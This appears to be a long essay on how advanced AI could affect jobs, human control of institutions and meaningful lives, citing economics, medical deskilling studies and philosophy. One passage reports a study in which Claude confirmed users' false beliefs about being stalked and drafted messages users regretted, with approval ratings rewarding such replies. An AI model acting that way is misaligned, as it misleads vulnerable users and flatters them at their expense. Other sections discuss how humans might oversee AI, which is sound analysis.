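Even in therapy, people don't reliably prefer human replies when they can't see the source. In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts, most of them clinical psychologists, and ChatGPT replied to 18 written scenarios about couples in difficulty. A panel of 830 people recognised the experts' replies 56 per cent of the time and ChatGPT's 51 per cent, barely better than guessing. They rated ChatGPT's replies 27.7 out of 35 and the experts' 26.1.

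Readers' ratings depended much more on who they believed had written a reply than on who actually wrote it. Replies they attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5, and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.8. The lowest ratings went to replies that therapists had written but readers attributed to ChatGPT.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a situation, such as a father's death, and chose whether a human or an AI would respond. In three experiments, they chose the human 57, 58 and 62 per cent of the time. They still rated the AI's replies as more empathetic, though the gap was small when the human replies came from a carefully chosen set, some of them written by trained crisis responders. In another study, described in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert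 humans*, people felt equally well heard by a person and by an AI when the replies were accurately labelled.

A majority of about 60 per cent wouldn't protect many jobs. These participants paid nothing extra for choosing the human, whereas a real therapist charges far more per hour than a chatbot. But a few written lines are a poor test of therapy, which also offers the company of someone who remembers you and turns up every week.

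### Can enough compute replace the human touch?

Restrepo thinks a machine can make up for lacking the human touch if enough compute goes into the task. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows you perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks whether you would still insist on a human. He also asks whether you would keep a sick child from a much better diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, a preference for people only raises the compute needed to replace them.

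This is convincing for diagnosis. Parents want the child to recover, and the doctor is a means to that. It doesn't work for sport, the counterexample that Thompson and colleagues give, because audiences pay to see human effort. A motorcycle is faster than any marathon runner, but it can't win a marathon, however powerful it is. Human chess has survived far stronger engines for the same reason. No amount of compute can do this work, so the cost of replacing athletes doesn't limit their pay, which depends only on what audiences will spend.

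Care falls between diagnosis and sport. Someone with a broken hip wants to heal, and a robot might lift them more gently than a nurse could. They may also want somebody to be sorry that they are in pain, and a machine that felt nothing could only imitate that. The share of nursing that customers would reserve for humans depends on how many of them care whether the sympathy is real, and evidence from Wenger and colleagues suggests that opinion is divided.

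### How spending changes as people get richer

Even a modest preference for human work could support many jobs if people spent a growing share of their income on it as they got richer. Spending shifted similarly when food became cheap. People could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and then services, and the share of American workers in farming fell from about 40 per cent in 1900 to under 2 per cent now. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors, and falling prices about a quarter. Today the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education.

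Phil Trammell, in his essay for Forethought, accepts that the rich spend more on human services at any one time but doubts that the share will rise over time. One of his formulas makes the disagreement precise. Suppose people's satisfaction is

N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services, and N measures the variety of machine-made goods. The more varied these goods are, the more slowly people tire of them. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit. If L stays at 1 because the number of people is fixed, human services take these shares of spending:

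| Quantity of machine-made goods (K) | Variety stays at 1 | Variety grows in step with quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |

If machines only made more of the same things, people would end up spending nearly all their money on services from other people. But if machines kept inventing new things to want, human services would take a shrinking share of spending, even though people liked them as much as ever.

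Trammell thinks history supports the second column of percentages. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. After a thousand years of growth, singers still get almost none of that money, mainly because people now have new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. Imas replies that craftsmen lost out to factories while most households were poor and needed cheap shirts, and that demand for craftsmen's work may recover once basic goods cost almost nothing. That is possible, but a superintelligence would presumably be very good at inventing new products that people want.

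Customers' time also limits demand for human work. People who spend an evening at a play can't spend it on anything else, so they might turn down even free tickets if the machine-made alternatives were good enough. Trammell makes the same point about human-cooked meals, since each one uses up some appetite.

### How many jobs, and at what pay?

Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in education, care, hospitality and local services, a little under a third of the total. Most of them exist today because machines can't do the work, so the count doesn't measure how many customers would still pay for a person once a good robot cost a tenth as much. Trammell's figures give a low estimate of that demand. Arts, entertainment and recreation, where people most obviously pay for a human, make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and the sector's wages come to less than 0.6 per cent.

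Those shares could still provide a living in a much larger economy. Wages are now about 60 per cent of national income. Suppose that automation made the economy ten times as large and that people spent 6 per cent of it on human labour. Total wages would be the same as now, so relational work could employ every current worker at today's average pay, though rents might be higher. If people spent only 0.6 per cent, the sector could still employ most adults, but average pay would be a tenth of today's and most of them couldn't live on it.

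Patel doubts that the share would hold up. He argues that only people want a human barista, and that the barista spends part of their wages on machine-made goods, while the machines that build factories and do research don't buy coffee. That money returns to human workers only if the machines' owners spend it on human services instead of reinvesting it in machines. Trammell expects the very rich to increasingly compete for status by owning impressive businesses, as some already do with sports teams and rocket companies.

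The income could also be very unequal. One singer can reach a billion listeners through recordings, so the most popular few could take most of what people spend on music. Trammell warns that a handful of top entertainers might keep the labour share up by themselves while everyone else's wages shrank as a fraction of income. Chess is an extreme case, with only a few dozen players earning a good income from top tournaments. A carer or primary-school teacher can't serve a million people at once, so the money in those jobs would be spread more widely. But many people can learn these jobs, and pay would fall if most displaced workers applied for them. Imas is right that the number of people is limited, but that makes workers scarce only if customers want more of them than there are.

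Poor countries would have a harder time. Imas says the argument works best in the developed world, where rising incomes can pay for the change. An economy that depends on exporting cheap goods could lose its customers before its own people were rich enough to hire one another.

### Who answers for a machine's work?

People might also keep jobs by vouching for what machines produce. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the result. Automation gets cheaper as compute does, but checking doesn't, because it takes human time and experience. They argue that early commercial AI concentrated on chat, images and short pieces of code because users can check these in seconds. As AI agents take on longer and riskier jobs, people who can reliably check the results become scarce and well paid.

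Catalini and his co-authors don't expect this advantage to last by itself, and they call the present arrangement of machines under human supervision "dynamically unstable". Firms that automate junior work stop training the people who would have become senior checkers, and experts record what they know in forms that train their replacements. Companies are also tempted to skip the checking, because they keep the profits while other people bear much of the risk. AI could check AI, but Catalini and his co-authors warn that the two may share blind spots. They propose investing heavily in people's ability to check, with the help of better tools and simulated practice. That might prolong the advantage considerably, although nobody has shown that people could keep up with a superintelligence.

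A person can be legally responsible for work even when a machine knows more about it. If a bridge collapses, someone has to pay, and perhaps lose a licence or go to prison, and a machine has no money or liberty to lose. But a promise to pay is credible because of the wealth behind it, and an insurer with a small staff can insure a million AI-drafted contracts. Catalini and his co-authors expect this kind of business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Much of its income would go to whoever put up the capital.

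The number of jobs for licensed professionals would depend on how much checking the law required. An engineer who had to spend an hour on each design could approve about 2,000 a year. If the law required only a signature, a few engineers could sign for a whole country, and the public would learn very little from their signatures.

### Judges, jurors and elected officials

Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary, so a country that let only people serve as judges would lose little growth. It might lose a great deal if it let only people run power stations.

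The case for human judges doesn't depend on their being more accurate. Someone on trial can reasonably want a judge who knows what it is to be afraid of prison, and a jury speaks for the community that has to live with the verdict. Voters, similarly, choose representatives who will live under the laws they pass. (Whether such people would still make the decisions, or only sign them, is a separate question.)

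But if machines judge better than people, reserving these offices for humans harms some people. Someone whom a human court wrongly convicts, and whom a machine would have cleared, has the same complaint as Restrepo's sick child. Courts could address much of that complaint by having machines test the evidence while people decide the verdict and the sentence. This works best if a human court must explain any departure from the machine's finding, but a court that never departed from it would be hard to distinguish from a machine court.

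Public offices such as legislator, judge and juror employ few people. Britain's House of Commons has 650 members for a population of nearly 70 million, and jurors usually serve for days or weeks and earn very little. A rich country could create many more such posts, for example by giving each judge fewer cases or choosing large panels of citizens by lot to review public decisions. Taxpayers would have to fund these posts, so the people in them would depend on voters, rather than customers, for their income.

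## Would people still control their own lives and institutions?

A parliament could keep all its members and still lose control of the country. Suppose ministers ask an AI system which laws to pass, the system drafts them, and members vote on 900 pages that none of them has time to read. The members would have formal control, since nothing becomes law without their votes. They would have effective control only if they also understood what they were deciding, could refuse, and could change what happens by refusing.

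People can meet some of these conditions and fail others. A clerk who has one minute to approve each benefit claim doesn't have time to understand it. A manager whose firm dismisses anyone who overrules the software may fully understand a decision but can't really refuse it. A town council can understand the plans for a data centre and vote against them, but change nothing because the national government approves the centre anyway.

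Effective control doesn't require people to know as much as the machine. A patient who agrees to an operation couldn't perform it, but they know what it is for and roughly how risky it is, and they can ask another surgeon or change their mind.

### Does relying on AI wear away skill?

People can lose effective control without anybody taking it from them. If they let a machine do their work for long enough, they may forget how to tell good work from bad.

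Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect among doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had its help. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was installed with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

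That is a drop of about a fifth, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who were used to the AI's prompts became less focused without them. But the mix of patients may also have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, and the centres gave the vacant appointments to people on their waiting lists. In that period, doctors with the AI's help found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the earlier rate, though that difference could be chance. A change in the patients would lower both figures, whereas lost skill should lower the AI-assisted figure less, because the AI should make up for at least some of it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

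Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of patients in the three phases, with no clear change. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 with AI, then back to 36.3 without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate was no better than the first. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so their results are uncertain. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a small loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish estimate.

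There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results reassuring. All the doctors studied in Poland and Norway had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the AI arrived, so those two studies can't show what would happen to people who trained with AI from the start and never developed the skill.

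Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Few sailors can still navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation gets them where they want to go. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a lost skill matters when people needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values, or act on those values.

### Handing over personal decisions

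Sharma and colleagues, led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for signs that people were losing these abilities while using Claude. In their example, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time lets an AI draft a public comment that doesn't express that view. The person's beliefs and values are intact, but the action doesn't match them.

The researchers had Claude itself rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The ratings run from none to severe and measure the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. In a check against human ratings, over 95 per cent of Claude's were within one level, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

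Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 that carried this risk. Risks were more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

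In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people who had sent such messages later told Claude things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice don't always tell the chatbot.

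Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Those who had sent messages they regretted were much less pleased, but those who had come to believe something false still rated the conversation highly. A company that trained its models only on immediate approval could therefore teach them to mislead people. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that developers use to score replies during training, having it choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite bad advice. The rate of disempowering replies changed little.

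The risks also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers don't know why. The timing roughly matches new model releases, but different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The study covers one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over months. It also didn't count the conversations that helped people understand their situation or act on their values, so it can't show whether Claude increased or reduced people's control on balance.

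### How an assistant can give people more control

There is a good case that AI gives people more control over their lives. With its help, a tenant who might once have signed anything can photograph a lease, learn that one clause is unenforceable, and write the landlord a firm letter in a second language. The tenant understands more and can refuse more, and the landlord is more likely to take the refusal seriously. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors gained something similar while they had the AI, which helped them find growths they would otherwise have missed.

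Delegating is also a choice, and often a sensible one. Someone who hands over their tax return and spends the weekend with their children hasn't lost control of anything they care about. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself.

The difficult case is an adviser that is nearly always right about what would suit you. Ignoring it would usually make your life worse, so you might stop considering alternatives. You could still refuse its advice, but that would help only if you could recognise the rare occasions when you should. People get more practice at this when they ask an assistant to explain the options than when they ask it what to do.

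A tenant with an AI assistant may face a landlord who has one too. If both are equally well advised, the tenant's position depends on whether the landlord needs tenants and whether a court would enforce the law, and better advice doesn't guarantee either.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever disobeyed anyone.

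1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People partly bring this about on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The rest comes from being needed. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and a ruler who needs soldiers avoids enraging the families they come from.
2. AI makes people less necessary. Firms and governments that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so even leaders who would like to keep them feel pressure to give way.
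3. The influence that came from being needed fades, and some of the deliberate kind, such as the power to strike, goes with it.
4. Markets and governments already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive media, and AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss in one area spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing people spend some of the money on influencing law and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.
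6. Eventually people can't command resources or change what happens, and may not be able to secure even food and shelter.

Kulveit and colleagues examine how taxes, security forces and law tie a state to its citizens. Citizens pay for the state, so it has a reason to help them prosper. They staff its army and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. Even dictators need guards, and guards have sometimes changed sides. Citizens also write and interpret the state's laws. AI could weaken all three ties, but the one through the security forces seems the most important, because people rely on it when the other two fail.

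Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out. If AI systems can write, spread and consume ideas, a destructive ideology could last much longer. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a moody and hostile character called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But this is weak evidence that culture could continue without people, because Sydney spread through people's fascination with it.

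People could lose influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools and wider audiences for their art than ever but little influence over the states around them. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI companies could weaken people's influence further, because they would come to depend on the state for money just as they lost their economic power over it.

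A slow process should give people time to notice and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a large assumption, because voters would surely notice mass unemployment and could demand a halt while they still had some leverage. They would have more time if Narayanan is right that organisations take decades to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that each firm, country and user gains from handing more over to AI, so those who hold back lose out immediately. Their argument holds only if this pressure outweighs public alarm for many years, which is possible but not certain.

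### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future economy run by AI to a country that depends on oil. Economists speak of a "resource curse" because many countries rich in minerals have poor populations and bad governments. A government funded by taxes on its people's work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, while one funded by oil needs wells, a port and loyal guards. Drago and Laine expect powerful states and companies to lose interest in ordinary people in the same way once AI does the work.

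Norway is a counterexample, since it is a major oil and gas exporter and one of the best-governed countries in the world. Norwegians had been electing a parliament for more than 150 years when drillers struck oil in the North Sea in 1969, and the state saves much of its oil income in a fund that belongs to the public. Botswana had a similar advantage, because it became independent as a democracy in 1966, a year before geologists found its first big diamond deposit. In 2024 its governing party lost an election and left office.

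In both countries, working institutions came before the money. This is encouraging for today's democracies, whose institutions would also predate most of the wealth from AI. It also suggests that part of the "curse" comes from bad government that predated the oil.

But Norway still depends on its citizens to do its work, pay most of its ordinary taxes and serve in its army. Its example shows only that a democracy can survive a large oil income while it still needs its people. The Gulf states, where migrants do most of the work, are closer to a country that doesn't need its citizens' labor. In Qatar the emir holds most of the power. Kuwaitis had an elected parliament that could challenge ministers until their emir suspended it in May 2024. Citizens of both countries have kept a comfortable life, but they have much less control over their government than Norwegians do.

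AI differs from oil in ways that could either weaken or strengthen citizens' power. Even the richest oil state depends on guards to patrol its streets, and they might refuse an order, whereas AI might replace them. But unlike oil, AI can also explain the state budget to a citizen or help thousands of people organise a campaign.

### Would votes, law and property be enough?

Many people already have rights and income without being economically useful. Retired people produce little for the market, yet governments spend large sums on them, partly because they vote. Shareholders who know nothing about a company can collect its dividends and vote out its directors. On this view, people would keep their power because the law gives it to them, even if nobody needed their labour.

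The support retired people receive is strong evidence against the idea that governments look after only people who are economically useful. It is weaker evidence about a world in which nobody is, because today's retirees live among workers who include their children and who expect to grow old themselves. If everyone were in the retirees' position, nobody would have economic leverage to use on their behalf.

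The reply also assumes that those who enforce the law will keep obeying it. A court can order a president to leave office, but somebody has to carry out the order. If machines did the work of soldiers and police, the outcome would depend on whether they obeyed the president or the court. A country could settle that by law and build the rule into the machines, if it acted while people could still insist on it. Elections also need voters who can form their own opinions, which would be harder if most of what they read came from systems designed to persuade them.

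### Could AI represent people's interests?

An aligned AI, one that reliably does what the people it serves want, could make up for much of what individuals lack. Each citizen could have an advocate that read every bill, explained how it would affect them, and answered a government consultation in an afternoon. The members of parliament in the earlier example would know what they were voting on, because their own AI advisers could go through the 900 pages for them.

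For this to work, the advocate has to serve the citizen rather than the company that built it or the state that licensed it. It also has to pursue what the citizen would want on reflection, which can differ from what pleases them at the time, as Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggest. Poorer people would also need advocates about as good as those that richer people and companies have.

Kulveit and colleagues also object that loyal AI systems may not produce a society that serves people. Each company's AI could do exactly what its managers asked while competition pushed every company to dismiss its staff. The best answer is that the same systems could show people where competition was leading and help them negotiate an agreement to stop it. People would still need enough power to make the companies comply, so the advice would be most useful early, before they lost that power.

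### Controlling AI as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. That work would give people income as well as power, since the economy would need them to do it.

People could check a sample of AI systems' decisions even if there were too many to check them all. Suppose AI systems make a million important decisions an hour, and a person can check one a minute. Checking them all would take nearly 17,000 people working at once, but checking one in 100 would take only about 170. The sample would quickly reveal a common fault, but it would be much worse at preventing rare disasters. If one decision in 10,000 were disastrous, there would be 100 of them every hour, and the checkers would see about one.

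People could keep more control by setting rules in advance, testing systems before release, and keeping the power to shut them down. This assumes that they could recognise a bad decision by a system more capable than they are, and that stopping it would be practical. A hospital can switch off a tool it started using last month, but would find that much harder after dismissing the staff who used to do the work. It also assumes that rival countries would accept the same delays, which would take an international agreement.

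### What governments promised in late 2026

Governments have started to say publicly that people must stay in control of AI. The first such statement between the United States and China covered only nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use them, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

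Presidents Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI remains under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

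An officer who approves a machine's target list in ten seconds would count as "involved" on a loose reading, but would have only formal control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, made a similar point in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without clear limits on which decisions people must make, he said, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

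Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the broadest declaration on 30 November, telling a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for the compact. The first, which comes close to a definition of effective control, is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is put to good use.

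So far the compact commits nobody to anything. Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute told him in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, may not sign. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

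These declarations mostly concern machines that escape their operators' control, whereas the machines in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario obey. Burnham said that elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future, but none of his four aims would protect citizens' power over their own government. A state whose AI followed every order could meet the first aim even if its citizens could not remove the people giving the orders.

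## Could life be good if human work were no longer needed?

Restrepo ends his paper on wages with the worry that people could keep their income and their vote after AGI but lose the recognition that work has given them, and the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. If half of today's workers stopped working, the economy would collapse. After AGI, people might still earn wages, but living standards would hardly change if half of them quit.

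Few people are individually irreplaceable at work even now. If one cashier resigns, the shop hires another and nobody gets any poorer. But the cashier still has a share in work that people couldn't do without. Machines would take away that share, though people would still be needed in other ways. A girl who wants her father at her swimming gala would miss him even if a robot came to cheer instead. It is hard to say how much a good life depends on being useful to strangers.

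### Severance and agency

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) lists five threats that automation poses to a good life. Three of them (distraction, manipulation and a world too opaque to understand) could arise even if everyone kept their jobs. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu ties the other two closely to the loss of work. The first, the severance problem, is that people's activity would no longer affect what happens in the world, so they couldn't regard good results as their own achievement. The second, the agency problem, is that people would have fewer chances to contribute something of value to others or to exercise their virtues.

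If drones rescued every swimmer in trouble, a lifeguard might be as strong a swimmer as ever, but she would no longer save anyone, which is the severance problem. She would also never have to decide whether to risk her life for a stranger, which is the agency problem.

Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, had already described where this could lead. A moral agent takes responsibility for what they do, while a moral patient is someone to whom good or bad things happen. Every healthy adult is both, but Danaher thinks the balance can shift because moral agency, like a muscle, weakens without exercise. He illustrates this with the film *WALL-E*, in which robots look after a spaceship's passengers so thoroughly that the passengers do nothing but eat and watch screens. This could happen without any malice, since the robots seem to care about the passengers.

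Danaher nevertheless wants machines to take over paid work. He accepts that many people enjoy their jobs and doesn't think they are deluded. His complaint is that each person gains by taking a job, but when everyone does, most people end up with insecure contracts, bosses who have arbitrary power over them, and work that fills their thoughts in the evenings. He compares this to other collective action problems, in which sensible individual choices add up to a bad result.

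Nobody can confine automation to the jobs people would be glad to lose. Machines good enough to end paid work could also make scientific discoveries and relieve suffering, which people might have hoped to do with their free time. Danaher calls this a paradox, since the technology that frees people from work could spoil the activities they hoped to pursue instead.

### Games without stakes

Danaher once proposed to solve the paradox by merging people with machines, much as Kurzweil hopes to. He came to doubt this because the technology might not arrive in time, and because enhanced people would be worth employing again, which would return them to the system he wants to escape.

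Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, argues instead that people should withdraw, leaving economic production, science and the relief of poverty largely to machines and spending their lives on family, friends and games. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a "voluntary triumph over unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could most easily get the ball into the hole by carrying it there and dropping it in, but they agree to use clubs because the difficulty is what makes it golf. Danaher adds that success in a game must serve no larger purpose, although the skills, friendships and disappointments that come with it are real.

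He thinks such a life could be good because it suits the craftsperson, who wants to do something well for its own sake. A furniture maker who no longer has to sell six chairs a week can spend a year on a single chair instead of cutting corners. Virtual worlds would widen the choice of games enormously. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of the book, they would also let people live by different ideals, so nobody would have to impose a single utopia on everyone.

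Games solve part of the severance problem, because if a machine plays your chess game for you, you haven't won it. They do much less for the agency problem, since winning a game rarely helps anybody. Under Danaher's plan, people would have to look mostly to family and friends for chances to help others.

Ober and Tasioulas, in *Work, Play, Reality*, reject the plan to replace work with games. They take their account of a good life from Aristotle and define achievement as the valuable use of one's powers to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end. They argue that getting a ball into a hole isn't a worthwhile end, so skill at golf can't replace what most nurses, plumbers or teachers get from their work. They also doubt that people play mainly to achieve things. Workers who kick a ball about at lunchtime are having fun, which is a different good. Finally, they argue that dealing with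 a world nobody designed for them teaches people things at work that a virtual world can't.

This is a good objection to games as a complete substitute for work, but it is less useful as a defence of work after superintelligence. If robot nurses could heal every patient faster, a hospital that kept its human nurses for the sake of their fulfilment would delay its patients' recovery, and the nurses would know it. Ober and Tasioulas themselves point out that people in well-paid but pointless office jobs often feel unfulfilled, however demanding the tasks, and nurses kept on for their own benefit would be in much the same position. Their argument therefore supports keeping human work where patients or customers really want a person to do it, and it is strongest while machines still need people's help.

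### Bostrom's solved world

Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* quotes Bill Gates asking what purpose people would have if they had solved problems like hunger and disease and the world kept getting more peaceful. Bostrom takes up that question in *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (2024). He assumes that technology has advanced as far as it can, that people have governed it well, and that everyone shares in the benefits.

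Bostrom argues that losing paid work would be the shallow part of the problem, because advanced technology could also remove the practical point of most hobbies and chores. People who run to stay fit could take a pill with the same effects. People who enjoy shopping for their homes might find that a machine could predict their tastes better than they could. Learning a language would take no study if a device could put it straight into the brain. Even parents might wonder whether a robot would bring up their child better. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, because people would have almost no instrumental reasons (reasons to do one thing for the sake of another) left.

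He then argues that quite a lot would be left. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now and have richer experiences, with more beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake, as someone might go for a run even if a pill offered the same benefits. They could set themselves artificial purposes, such as winning a game whose rules forbid help from machines. They could also have purposes that come from their ties to other people and to the past. For example, a community may want its own members to sing at a funeral rather than play a perfect recording.

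Ties to other people seem the most promising of these, because they give someone a reason to do things that doesn't depend on being the best at anything. If your sister wants a birthday cake that you baked, no machine can supply it. Because the cake matters to her, it isn't trivial in the way a golf score is, and it would probably count as a worthwhile end even for Ober and Tasioulas. But such purposes require people who want something from you in particular. Someone with no family and few friends would have little to replace a job with, and the job may have been their main contact with other people.

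Bostrom's book is a philosopher's thought experiment, so it can't show how people would actually feel. The nearest evidence comes from people who already live without work.

### The unemployed and the retired

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, brings together research on several such groups. Losing a job lowers people's satisfaction with life and harms their mental health by more than the lost income explains, and the harm grows the longer they are out of work. After plant closures in Denmark, the workers' death rate was 79 per cent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later, even though Denmark has a generous welfare system. Although unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives, some research finds that their moods during the day are about as good as those of people with jobs.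 Many people don't enjoy working, and the unemployed have more leisure.

Most retired people do well without work. In large American surveys, over 90 per cent say they are satisfied with their lives. A study that followed people through retirement found that about 70 per cent hardly changed, about 25 per cent dipped and then recovered, and about 5 per cent became happier. No group went into lasting decline, but the study included only people who lived for roughly eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some of the worst cases. However, comparisons between countries with different pension ages suggest that retiring early causes a significant drop in cognitive ability.

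Chan and colleagues explain the difference between these groups by three factors, the first of which is choice. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they were forced to stop working, for example by bad health or a layoff. They report worse physical and mental health than people who retired willingly, even after researchers adjust for health and income. Mothers show a similar pattern. In one study, mothers at home who wanted a job struggled most, more than mothers who worked only because they needed the money and would rather have been at home.

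People also need to keep their choices over time. Women with their own earnings find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage, and those earnings don't make happily married women more likely to divorce. When couples divorce after the age of 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and the man's by 21 per cent. Women lose more largely because more of them gave up paid work to raise children. A spouse can live contentedly on someone else's income for decades and discover the risk only when the arrangement ends. Citizens who lived on payments from a state that no longer needed their labour would run a similar risk, and would find it harder to leave than a spouse would.

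### What a job provides besides money

The second factor is whether people can get elsewhere what a job used to give them. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that employment has five "latent" benefits, which are not the reasons people take jobs: a structure to the day, contact with people outside the family, status and identity, regular activity, and a part in some collective purpose. She thought unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these benefits, while the psychologist David Fryer thought they suffer mainly because they are short of money and so can't plan their lives.

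Both seem to have been partly right. A study of unemployed Australians found that financial strain predicted their wellbeing better than anything else. Status, time structure and collective purpose also mattered, while social contact and regular activity did not. The result for social contact fits European surveys, in which unemployed people often see as much of their friends and family as anyone else. They do give up clubs and expensive outings, mostly because they can't afford them.

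A monthly payment could therefore remove the largest single cause of distress but leave the others. Retired people make up for some of these by volunteering. Older adults benefit from as little as an hour a week and gain little more beyond about two hours. Hobbies also help, especially physical ones. Occasionally looking after grandchildren is good for people's mental health, but being their main carer often isn't.

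The third factor is social context. In a German study, unemployed people became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they reached pension age and counted as retired. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but their label changed from someone who ought to be working to someone who has earned a rest. Across Europe, depression fell by 23 per cent among people who passed their country's early retirement age, again without any significant rise in government payments or social activity.

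Part of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect. Research in Britain supports this, since unemployment there hurts people less when their partner, other adults in their household, or others of the same sex in their region are also out of work. If nobody had a job, people would not be ashamed of being out of work. But someone who lost their job early, while most of their neighbours still worked, would feel that shame in full.

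### Nobody in these studies lived in a world without work

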